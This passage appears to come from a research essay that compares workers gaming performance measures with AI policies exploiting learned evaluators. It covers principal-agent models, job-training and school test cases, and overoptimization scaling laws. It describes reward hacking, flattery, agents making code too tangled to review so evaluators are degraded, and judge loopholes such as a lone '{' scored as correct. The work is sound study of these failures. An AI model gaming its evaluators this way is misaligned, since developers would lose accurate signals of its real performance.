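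The inference also requires that the policy's disadvantages outweigh its number of attempts. There is a strong case that the Edgenuity family and the Kenyan phone users were faster than trained policies when speed is measured in scored attempts, but the case is much weaker in calendar time. The record is also incomplete, because the best-hidden gaming never enters it. It therefore probably understates how well workers game, which supports the view that they are good at it but makes the record a poor upper limit on how well policies can game.

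Millidge compares AI training with a legal system, where prosecutors, defendants and appeal courts also try to settle the truth without an infallible judge. He writes that training applies vastly more optimization pressure than a legal system does, but that developers have much greater transparency and total control over the incentives. For example, they can interrupt a policy at a random point, require it to state how likely its task is to be impossible, and reward it for accuracy. He tentatively concludes that this makes the problem both more tractable and more dangerous, because a system that withstands more pressure also fails more severely when it does fail.

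## The case that organizational evidence shows what is gamed but not how fast

The third view holds that the organizational record can't serve as a benchmark for speed, as the first two views assume it can. Economists have a good theory of why people game measures, and it applies fairly well to trained policies, but it explains where effort goes and doesn't predict how long the shift takes. A developer can therefore learn from employers' experience that a policy will probably neglect whatever the evaluator leaves out, but not whether this will take a hundred training steps or a million.

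### The multitask model

The theory concerns a principal, such as an employer, who pays an agent, such as a worker, without being able to observe everything he does. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. The employer receives a noisy signal of some of the results and pays a fixed wage plus a commission on each signal. The commission makes the worker work harder, but it also draws his attention away from tasks that carry none.

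Their main example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best commission on basic skills is

value of basic skills − (value of higher-order thinking × displacement),

where displacement is how much effort on higher-order thinking the teacher drops for each extra unit on basic skills. Suppose a unit of effort is worth 10 on basic skills and 15 on higher-order thinking, and the displacement is one half. The best commission is then 10 − 7.5, or 2.5. At a displacement of two-thirds it is zero, and above that the school would do better to penalize high test scores.

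Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and commercial builders' contracts often include one. Homeowners can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If these are essential and the contractor can shift effort freely between them and speed, any bonus for speed will lead the contractor to put all effort into speed, so a fixed fee works best. This result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus because they enjoy working up to a point.

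In a related model, Baker (1992) considered a measure that tracks a worker's contribution better in some circumstances than in others. For example, a repairman paid per job may hurry to houses with quick jobs and put off urgent repairs. Economists can test for such distortion by checking whether a measure's link to the true goal weakens once pay depends on it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comparisons of contracts. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force instead of using independent representatives. Fast-food chains let franchisees keep at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus. These comparisons support the idea that incentives depend on what firms can measure, but they don't show how long anyone took to exploit a contract.

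### Effective weights and the distortion index

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) had already applied the multitask result to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, warning that focusing on the measurable task may worsen performance on the unmeasurable one. A longer version with the same title (2018) gives the example of a designer who thinks of fetching coffee as one task when it is really two: getting the coffee and not hurting people in the break room.

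Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the idea into a formula. A response has N dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and brevity, and the evaluator covers K of them. The policy has a limited amount of effort, roughly the computation it spends on a response, and each dimension improves with effort at a diminishing rate. Let w be how much the developer values a dimension and r how much the evaluator rewards it. The policy behaves as if it gave each dimension an effective weight of

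λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluator covers it, and

(1 − λ)w if it does not.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the policy's behavior. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing the policy's behavior with and without evaluation. They claim only that this behavior fits the formula, not that a policy literally makes the calculation.

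Their distortion index for a dimension is its effective weight divided by w. Uncovered dimensions all have the lowest index, 1 − λ, so the policy should neglect them most. For example, if raters can't tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasant wrong one, the reward model overweights user satisfaction and the policy learns to flatter.

A small case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a policy writes software, and its evaluator runs tests but never checks whether the code is easy to maintain. Passing tests and maintainability matter equally, so each has a true weight of 1. Output in each is the square root of effort, r is 1 for the tests, and λ is 0.8. The effective weights are then

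- passing tests: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1
- maintainability: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

If output is the square root of effort, the best split of effort is proportional to the squares of these weights, 1 to 0.04. The policy puts 96 percent of its effort into passing tests and 4 percent into maintainability, while the developer would want an even split. Compared with an even split, the proxy score rises by 39 percent, but the true value, the sum of both outputs, falls by about 17 percent, from 1.41 to 1.18.

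| λ | Effort on passing tests | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 0.5 | 80 percent | 5 percent |
| 0.8 | 96 percent | 17 percent |
| 0.95 | 99.8 percent | 26 percent |

Because of diminishing returns, shifting effort toward the tests lowers overall quality only slightly at first, so a developer who looked only at overall quality could miss a policy that already puts four-fifths of its effort into the tests.

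Medical question-answering provides a real case of the same pattern. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes policies trained on detailed rubrics and then tested on criteria written by practicing clinicians, which the developers kept out of training. These criteria include whether a response states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. Under one way of combining the rubric's criteria into a reward, the rubric score rose while the score on the clinicians' criteria fell below that of the untrained model. An AI judge assigned both scores, so the gold score, based on the clinicians' criteria, is imperfect.

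### Problems with the index

The index requires r and w to be on the same scale. In the software example, changing r from 1 to 2 raises the share of effort on tests to 99 percent, and changing it to 0.1 lowers the share to 66 percent. Wang and Huang propose to get r from the reward model's derivatives and w by asking experts or users, but this doesn't give a way to convert between the two. The units of a reward model's scores have no fixed relation to a developer's opinion of how much maintainability matters.

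Their claim that effort on a covered dimension falls below the ideal whenever its index is under 1 is also wrong as stated. If r is 0.9 in the software example, the index for passing tests is 0.92, yet the policy still spends 95 percent of its effort there. Whether effort falls below the ideal depends on how the index compares with the others, here 0.92 against 0.2.

Wang and Huang's claim that reward hacking is inevitable also goes too far. They treat an evaluator that gives a single score as covering a single dimension, but one score can depend on every dimension. If maintainability raised the score as much as passing tests did, the policy would split its effort evenly. The distortion comes from missing or mistaken weights, and a developer who had all the right weights would avoid it. Nobody has them for a complicated task, so this objection weakens the theorem more than the prediction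 that reward hacking will occur in practice.

A developer must also name a dimension before calculating its index. Wang and Huang concede that N depends on how the analyst divides up quality, but reply that their conclusion holds for any division in which the evaluator misses something. That is enough to predict neglect but not to identify exploits. Applied to Edgenuity's grading software, the index might have predicted that pupils would neglect coherent prose, but it would not have predicted that they would submit a jumble of keywords.

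### An equilibrium without a time path

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker makes "a one-time choice" of how to divide his effort. They show that this assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because even when he can adjust his effort continuously and see his results as he goes, the best contract leads him to keep his effort constant. He knows from the start how effort turns into pay, so he has no use for the feedback. The model therefore leaves out the period in which a worker or a policy learns what the evaluator rewards, which is the period a comparison of speed needs to measure.

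Wang and Huang's model also covers a single period, and they list a multi-period version as future work. In their framework, the number of dimensions to check grows with the number of tools an AI agent can use. Each tool adds a dimension, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If one pair in five interacts, 10 tools create at least 19 dimensions and 100 tools at least 1,090. An evaluator with one criterion per tool would cover at most 53 percent of them with 10 tools and 9 percent with 100. The framework therefore predicts more neglect in agents with more tools, but not how many training steps the neglect takes to appear.

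A developer could measure λ every day during training and plot its rise. The speed would come from those measurements, because the model only converts each value of λ into a division of effort. It gives the same 96-to-4 split for a policy whose λ reaches 0.8 in a day as for a salesman whose λ takes a career to reach it.

Discovery is hard to add to these models. In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) looked for models in which the principal doesn't know everything the agent can do. They found a few, including one in which a worker can inflate his short-run performance at his employer's later expense. That model assumes her ignorance, and the harm follows from it almost directly. Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in assumptions can reverse results in this literature, and that only two papers made the principal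 less rational than the agent. Hanson replied that people can raise the same complaint about any theory. He is right that the complaint doesn't make the models useless, but they still contain no variable for how long discovery takes.

The third view has its own weakness, because speed and direction aren't fully separable. Suppose a policy starts with two exploits. One appears in 1 of 100 responses and the other in 1 of 1,000,000, and the rare one scores twice as far above ordinary responses. Each training step multiplies the odds of the common exploit against an ordinary response by e^0.1, and those of the rare one by e^0.2. By step 60, the common exploit makes up 78 percent of responses and the rare one 3 percent. They are equally frequent at about step 92, and by step 150 the initially rare one makes up more than 99 percent.

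A developer who stops training at step 60 finds the common exploit, not the rare one that an equilibrium model predicts. The theory therefore predicts what a policy will game only if training runs long enough to reach equilibrium. Developers often stop early or restrain the policy with a KL penalty, so they may learn little from workers' habits about which exploit will appear first.

### From gaming an evaluator to degrading it

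Wang and Huang also consider agents that can weaken the evaluation itself. They call ordinary shifting of effort the Goodhart regime and this weakening the Campbell regime. There, the agent spends part of its effort on output that is hard to judge, such as code so tangled that a reviewer can't tell whether it is sound.

Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent switches from one regime to the other at some capability threshold. An agent with few resources gains most from real work, because each dimension still has a lot of room to improve. As its resources grow, further work brings diminishing returns, until the agent gains more by confusing the evaluator. They suspect there may be a range above the threshold in which a more capable AI leaves its developer worse off.

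Wang and Huang show that the gain from confusing the evaluator could overtake the other gain, but they don't prove that it generally stays ahead. Their assumption that evaluators get worse at judging more capable agents is plausible but doubtful where evaluators improve as well, which is the hope behind recursive reward modeling. They also write that nobody has cleanly observed agents degrading a contract in human organizations. Campbell's police officers, who failed to record complaints, come close to an example.

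If the conjecture is right, evidence from ordinary workplaces could mislead developers even about what policies game, because most workers may be below the capability threshold. Developers still couldn't use the conjecture to predict when a policy will cross the threshold, because nobody has measured it, and reaching it might take one training run or many.

### Corporations as a test bed

Some writers on AI forums see corporations as a place to test alignment methods. *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* starts from amplification, a relative of recursive reward modeling in which a person tackles a hard task with the help of many assistants. The post argues that a company is a special case of this scheme, because the assistants can be hired people. A method for keeping AI subsystems aligned should then also work on employees, or its inventors should be able to explain why it doesn't.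 The post concludes that one could test the method by using it to run a company.

In one of its hypothetical cases, engineers raise the number of clicks on a social network. An executive who studied users might learn that showing fairly clickable posts adds value but showing the most clickable ones destroys it. She could turn this into a short instruction for the engineers without understanding their software. The author suspects that this seldom happens in practice.

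A commenter objected that many alignment methods depend on forms of control that employers don't have over staff, such as writing an AI's goals as mathematics. People also fail in different ways, for example by getting bored. And two AI designs that behave differently could correspond to the same arrangement of people, so a trial with people would give the wrong prediction for at least one of them. The author replied that the comparison is meant for schemes whose parts are black boxes.

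The test could still teach a developer about recursive reward modeling. Suppose a company pays planners for plans that pass review and pays critics for each objection that a reviewer accepts. After a year, the critics may be submitting many trivial objections that sound serious, and the planners may be avoiding the critics' favorite topics. This would be evidence about which parts of the work the reward scheme neglects and which fixes to try. The company could also compare commissions with fixed salaries, based on the multitask model.

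But the year would not help predict how fast a policy learns to game its evaluator, because the workers' speed would depend on how often the company pays them, how quickly they talk to one another, and how willing they are to risk their jobs. A policy's speed would depend largely on how often its responses already contain the same tricks when training starts.

Corporate failures are weaker evidence than a controlled trial. *My take on AI Alignment* (2025) calls the continuing failure to align corporations with the public good a live demonstration that people can't solve alignment problems. On the third view, these failures show that rewarding one measurable thing, such as profit, leads organizations to neglect others. They don't show that an evaluator would fail in the same way if its developer could retrain it every few days, since governments rarely revise the rules for corporations that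 often.

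## How long workers have taken to game a measure

Economic models of gaming leave out time, but some workplaces have dated records. The fullest record comes from a job-training program that the American government set up for poor adults in 1982. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, trace its performance measures over about twenty years. Officials introduced a measure, local managers learned to game it, officials noticed and changed it, and managers adjusted again.

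### Job-training centers and their files

More than 620 local centers ran the program. The Department of Labor gave them wide discretion over whom to admit and how to train them, and it used performance measures instead of detailed rules. Centers that did well on the measures received modest budget increases.

The program was meant to raise trainees' earnings over the rest of their working lives. Nobody can observe what trainees would have earned without the training, but researchers can estimate the program's effect with an experiment that admits some applicants at random and turns the others away. Such an experiment at 16 of the centers took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million.

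The department needed results sooner and more cheaply, so it used a proxy. In the program's early years, the main measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the center closed their files. The centers decided when to close a file.

Officials had already tried similar measures, without tying money to them, at the end of an earlier program. The department noticed then that some centers kept trainees on their books for two or three years after the last contact. A trainee without a job counted as a failure only once the center closed the file, so keeping it open hid the failure. Courty and Marschke think the centers did this to protect their scores. Some of it may have been neglect, since some of the files may already have been idle when officials introduced the measures.

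The new program therefore required centers to close the file of anyone who had received no training for 90 days. Within that window, centers on average followed the strategy that produces the highest score. If a trainee had a job on the last day of training, they closed the file at once, because many trainees soon lost their jobs and waiting could turn a success into a failure. If a trainee found a job later in the window, they closed the file as soon as the job began. If a trainee found none, they waited until the last day. Courty and Marschke calculate that the measured employment rate would have been about 20 percent lower if centers had had to report on the day training ended.

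Timing also mattered at the end of the year, because each year's score started from zero. Suppose a center with a target of 64 percent has closed 200 files, 130 of them for people with jobs, for a rate of 65 percent. It also has 10 idle trainees without jobs. Closing their files now would lower the rate to 62 percent and cost the center its award, so it does better to wait until the new year. A center with 160 successes out of 200 can close all 10 and still reach 76 percent, and a center at 50 percent has already missed its target, so it loses nothing by closing them. Real centers closed the files of jobless trainees sooner when they were far above or far below the target, which is hard to explain as an effort to help the trainees.

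The centers that gamed the measure most produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke infer that watching the files took staff time away from training. Centers with weak training may also have had more reason to manipulate their scores, so the gaming could be a result of poor work as well as a cause.

In 1990 the department replaced the measure, partly because government auditors had found that it pushed centers toward quick job placement. The new measures counted the weeks trainees worked and the money they earned in the three months after their files closed, so a center could no longer pick a single favorable day. In early 1994, Courty and Marschke surveyed the 16 centers that had taken part in the experiment, and 11 answered a question about those three months. Nine described steps they took during the period. One center phoned trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13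 to check whether they were "ready for follow-up survey", and arranged counseling for anyone out of work. Another paid for childcare, transport and clothing. The managers said the contact and the help with finding work stopped after week 13.

Some of this help was probably good for the trainees, which is why the department had allowed it. But a need for childcare doesn't end in the thirteenth week, so the sudden stop suggests that the measure determined how long the help lasted. The managers were answering from memory, and the survey can't show when the practice began.

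The measures then stayed much the same until 2000, when a new law extended the follow-up to six months and added a comparison of earnings before and after training. The change was partly a response to "cream skimming", in which centers admit people who would probably find work anyway. Opponents had predicted cream skimming when the program began, so managers probably did not need years to discover it. The practice continued after the reform. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) quotes a 2002 government audit, which concluded that the need to meet targets "may be the driving factor" in who received services.

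### A test for hidden gaming

Researchers could see the centers' timing because each file recorded when training ended and when the file closed. Most gaming leaves no such record. *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) proposes a way to detect gaming without knowing how it is done. The researcher measures the correlation between the score and the true goal before anyone is paid for the score, and again afterward. If the correlation falls, the reward has distorted the measure.

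Suppose a center's score is at first its real quality plus random noise, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between score and quality is 1/√2, or 0.71. Once the score brings in money, some centers inflate it much more than others. If the inflation has a variance of 2 and is unrelated to quality, the variance of the scores rises from 2 to 4 and the correlation falls to 1/√4, or 0.5.

The covariance between score and quality is still 1 in this example, because the inflation did not reduce quality. If each unit of inflation also lowers quality by half a unit, perhaps by using up staff time, the covariance falls to 1 − ½ × 2 = 0. A fall in the covariance is therefore evidence of the more harmful kind of gaming, as long as overall incentives have not weakened.

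The test detects gaming only where some people do more of it than others. If every center inflated its score by the same amount, neither the correlation nor the covariance would change.

Courty and Marschke applied the test to data from a public-sector organization and found evidence consistent with distortion. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, identify the organization as the job-training program and call the support weak. They then applied the test to executives' bonuses. In the 1990s, many American companies began basing top managers' pay on Economic Value Added, which is after-tax operating profit minus a charge for the capital the company uses. A company with $50 million of profit and $400 million of capital, charged at 10 percent, has an Economic Value Added of $10 million. The bonuses depended on the yearly change in this figure. Sloof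 and van Praag used the return to shareholders relative to other companies as the true goal.

The companies had chosen the measure themselves, and a board is more likely to adopt a measure that has recently tracked its share price unusually well. An unusually high correlation tends to fall on its own, so Sloof and van Praag compared the adopters with two groups of companies that did not use such a measure. One group matched the adopters in industry and size, and the other in how well the measure had tracked shareholder returns beforehand. The correlations below cover the eight years before adoption and the eight years after.

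| Comparison | Adopters, before | Adopters, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same industry and size (34 pairs) | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Similar correlation beforehand (31 pairs) | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The correlation among adopters almost vanished. In the second comparison, which is more convincing because it accounts for the tendency of high correlations to fall back, the adopters' correlation fell by 0.16 more than the other companies'. With ten years on each side, the gap shrank to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. The adopters' covariance also fell relative to that of the other companies, which Sloof and van Praag read as evidence of gaming. But most of that difference came from a rise among the other companies, and the fall among the adopters was mostly too small to be statistically significant.

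This is fair evidence that paying for a measure weakens it, but it shows very little about how soon that happens. The later figure combines eight years of data, so it would look the same whether managers learned to exploit a bonus scheme in its first year or its fourth.

### A new test in one school district

Schools provide better evidence of timing, because pupils take tests every year and an old test can be given again. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor American city district that published each school's results and changed its commercial test after 1986. In 1990 they gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

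The scores are in grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the level of a typical pupil in the seventh month of third grade. The median school scored as follows in mathematics:

| Year | Test | Median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, last official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

Scores dropped by about half a school year when the test changed, partly because the publisher scored the new test against a more recent and stronger national sample. They then recovered, mostly between the first and second years. By 1990 the median school did about as well on the new test as it once had on the old one, but its score on the old test was now four months lower.

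Teachers and schools learned the new test. The pupils can't have learned it by taking it repeatedly, because the children were different each year. When the second round of testing began, teachers and schools had seen only one set of results, but they had also seen the test itself, from which a teacher can learn much more than from a score. Some of the adjustment was probably teachers shifting their ordinary lessons toward what the test covered, with no intention of gaming it.

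Koretz and colleagues checked whether pupils tried less hard on a test that didn't count by giving some of them a parallel form of the current official test. These pupils' scores differed from the official ones by no more than a month. Other pupils took a test that covered the same material with different kinds of question, including open-ended ones. They scored seven months lower in mathematics than on the official test, even after the researchers used two other districts to adjust for the harder format. Much of the apparent recovery was therefore specific to the official test.

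In reading, the median school dropped from 3.8 to 3.0 when the test changed and had gained only one month by 1990. The same schools, under the same pressure and with the same annual feedback, mostly adapted to a new mathematics test within two years but did not adapt to a new reading test within three. How long gaming takes depends heavily on what the test measures, so a single figure for how fast schools game tests would mean little.

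*Source of Lake Wobegon* criticizes the study for covering one unidentified district and unidentified tests. The complaint is fair, because nobody can check the result or say how typical the district was. Koretz and colleagues had to promise confidentiality to get access. Many districts turned them down, and one withdrew a few weeks before testing, citing the political risk of being identified.

### Cheating that needs no discovery

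Workers can game some measures without any trial and error, for example by changing a pupil's answers on a test. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimates that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on standardized tests in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year. Willingness to cheat varied, and the amount of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

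Jacob and Levitt found the cheating with a program that looked for classrooms with both unexpected jumps in test scores and unusual patterns of answers. According to Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat*, Chicago attached high stakes to its tests in 1996, and in 2002 Jacob and Levitt worked with the school administration to retest classrooms under close supervision. They report that the retests confirmed that their method could tell cheating from outstanding teaching.

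The program works on stored records, so it can find cheating in years when nobody was looking for it. Jacob and Levitt used it to examine what happened when the stakes rose in 1996. From the retests alone, gaming would seem to have taken six years to appear. Few other organizations keep records that allow such a check on past years.

### People facing an algorithm

In most of these cases, official feedback came once a year, so people may have been slow because they had little to learn from rather than because they learn slowly. The Kenyan phone experiment, in which only some participants saw the formula behind their weekly payment, helps separate these explanations.

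*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) gives a fuller account of that experiment. The formula for high income paid people for making calls and charged them for sending texts. People who knew only that the app would reward them for seeming rich made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, so on average they moved the wrong way on both. People who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. All four figures are imprecise, but the pattern held across the formulas the researchers tried. When people could see the formula, 75 percent of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction, compared with 39 percent when they couldn't, which is worse than guessing.

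Participants who saw the formula also got a phone calculator with sliders that showed what any change in behavior would earn. They had six days to respond and needed no previous score on that formula. So people can adapt to a measure within a week if they know how it works and can see immediately what a change would earn. The experiment can't separate the effects of the formula and the calculator because participants received them together.

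It also doesn't show how fast people would learn a hidden formula by trial and error. Participants drew a new challenge at random each week and found out what they had earned only after the week ended, so they had little chance to practice against any one formula. The case of a swindler who targeted a phone-based lender is closer to trial and error. According to a news report that Björkegren and colleagues quote, he used 30 SIM cards to generate data and studied the lender's approvals for several months until he had worked out its algorithm. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

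The 30 cards let him run many trials at once, as a training program does on a far larger scale, but it still took him months. This is a single case, and the report doesn't say how many loan applications he made or how quickly the lender answered them, so it's unclear whether he learned slowly or mostly waited for replies.

### Dates of gaming and dates of discovery

The dated cases can be compared by counting how many official results people had received by the time the gaming was visible.

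| Case | Measure began | Gaming visible by | Official results received by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-training centers, three-month follow-up | 1990 | Early 1994 | Three or four |
| Job-training centers, new law | 2000 | 2002 | One or two |
| School district, mathematics | 1987 | 1988 | One |
| School district, reading | 1987 | Not by 1990 | Three |
| Kenyan phone users who saw the formula | Start of the week | Same week | None |

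The counts are small, but they understate how much feedback people had, because a center's manager knew which trainees had jobs and could work out the center's rate on any day of the year.

Most of the dates are upper limits on how long workers took to start gaming a measure. Courty and Marschke learned of the week-13 phone calls in early 1994 because they ran their survey then, but they might have heard the same thing in 1991. The survey shows only that the practice began at some point in a period of about four years. Dating gaming by its discovery therefore makes workers look slower than they were, and the error is largest where audits are rare.

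The date of a reform is no better a guide. Until 1990 the job-training centers were also judged on cost, measured as their spending divided by the number of trainees who had jobs when their files closed. Officials dropped the measure that year, saying it had discouraged longer training. But firms that sold classroom training, which is expensive, had lobbied against the measure, so the date may mark when the lobbying succeeded rather than when anyone noticed a problem.

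Other gaps in the record distort it in different directions. The best-hidden gaming is missing, and if the people who hide it well are also quick to find it, the record leaves out some of the fastest cases and makes workers look slower than they are. But researchers seldom write about measures that people took twenty years to game, or never gamed, which makes workers look faster than they are. The districts that refused to take part in the school study may have had more to hide than the one that agreed. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so adding or subtracting a few years can't correct for them.

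To date the start of gaming more precisely, researchers would need a gold score at regular intervals. If Koretz and colleagues had given the old test to a random sample of classrooms every spring from 1987, they could have measured the gap between the two tests each year. Courty and Marschke suggest preventing gaming by measuring trainees' employment on a random date that the centers don't know in advance. A department could instead keep its usual measure and use the random date only as a check, which would show when the two figures began to diverge.

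With enough organizations, researchers could also apply the correlation test separately to each year after a reward begins. The random error in a correlation is roughly 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of organizations. That is 0.28 for the 16 centers in the job-training experiment and 0.18 for 34 companies, so researchers could not distinguish a fall of 0.2 from one year to the next from random error. With all 620 centers the error is 0.04, and they could detect the fall. But at the experiment's cost per center, a proper evaluation of all 620 would have cost about $800 million, and the program gave out only modest awards.

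An easier method is to look for the traces that a particular trick leaves in routine records. The job-training centers' files showed when each person's training ended and when the center closed the file. A researcher could count, for each month since the 90-day rule began, how many jobless trainees' files closed on exactly the last permitted day. A jump in that number would date the gaming to within a few weeks, even if officials noticed it much later. The same records would show how many files each center had closed by then, the closest workplace equivalent to a count of scored attempts.

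## How soon training exploits a learned evaluator

Developers can tell when gaming begins more precisely than the researchers who studied job-training centers and schools could. They can save a copy of the policy at any training step, score each copy with both the learned evaluator and a better measure, and see when the two scores diverge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first extensive measurements of this kind, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family that are small by today's standards.

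### Where quality peaks

Because human judgments would have cost too much, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters to supply the gold score. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90,000 of the comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy.

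They used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. In one example, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the best of 30,000 responses, about a pothole, had a good gold score again. Averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

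The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose gold score is set to zero. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b × d) | d(a − b × log d) |
| Distance at the peak | d = a/(2b) | d = e^(a/b − 1) |
| Height of the peak | a²/(4b) | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
| Back to the starting level | d = a/b | d = e^(a/b) |
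| Example with a = 1, b = 0.5 | Peak at 1 nat, back at 4 nats | Peak at 7.4 nats, back at 55 nats |

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked at a higher KL divergence. In the example for reinforcement learning, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats. The size of the policy mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. This counts against the idea that a more capable policy exploits a given evaluator sooner, but the comparison covers only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues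 warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the evaluator.

In these experiments, the KL divergence without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The formula for reinforcement learning implies that a policy whose quality peaks at step 200 returns to its starting quality at about step 540.

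A similar curve appears when developers skip the reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimization train the policy directly on pairs of responses that people have compared. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the gold score. When they let the policy move far from its starting point, quality peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then declined. Models with 1 billion parameters deteriorated almost immediately, while those with 6.9 billion held up better. One network is both the policy and, implicitly, the reward model in these methods, so the larger models may have held up better because they were better evaluators.

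### Random errors and extreme errors

The simplest explanation of the gap between proxy and gold is noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus a random error that has nothing to do with quality, and both follow normal distributions. Then, on average,

gain in quality = gain in proxy score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the error has the same variance as quality, half of the proxy gain is real, so a response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. If the error has three times the variance of quality, a quarter of the gain is real.

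Under this model, the gold score lags behind the proxy from the first step but never falls. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so something else must have caused the drop. They attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Errors that are unrelated to quality can still reverse the gains if some of them are very large. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator's error exceeds s with probability 1/s², for any s above 1. Quality reaches 10 less than once in 10²³ responses, while the error exceeds 10 about once in 100, so a score of 10 almost certainly reflects an error. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are this common.

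*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of selecting for high scores on a measure depends on the tail of the measure's errors. With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the highest-scoring options shrinks toward zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors have a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the correlation can turn negative, so that choosing still higher scores makes the result worse. As a rough guide, the paper estimates that when a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, it can be counterproductive to be more selective than taking the top half of the options. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 percent, and safely picking the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

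A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that an evaluator gives scores above s with probability 1/s², and that a policy raises the frequency of responses scoring above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand. Its average score rises by about 2 points, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.006 nats. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 2 points would require at least 2 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy scores and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, but are no better than it.

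The proof shows that such policies exist, not that training reaches them, and a response that appears once in a million may never come up during training. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open language reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring nonsense also found little. A policy that used the best result 1 percent of the time would have moved 13 nats to gain less than 0.03 points. Limiting the range of the score removes the danger, and many AI judges already do this by grading pass or fail.

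If an evaluator's errors are independent of quality, picking responses with ever higher scores can at worst bring average quality back to roughly its starting level, even if the errors are heavy-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst options, so expected quality sinks toward its minimum as the score an option must exceed rises. In one version of the example, doubling that score cuts expected quality to a quarter. In real training, errors often do depend on quality, because the evaluator overrates particular kinds of bad response.

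### Recent runs, counted in scored attempts

The curves show how far a policy can move before quality suffers. Several recent experiments also make it possible to count how many scored attempts it takes to reach that point.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Only 19 of the untrained policy's roughly 175,000 responses matched any of 14 known patterns of this kind, and no exploit took hold when the researchers trained the policy for 300 steps against a judge with these weaknesses. They therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples, with each pattern appearing in 0.3 to 4 percent of them.

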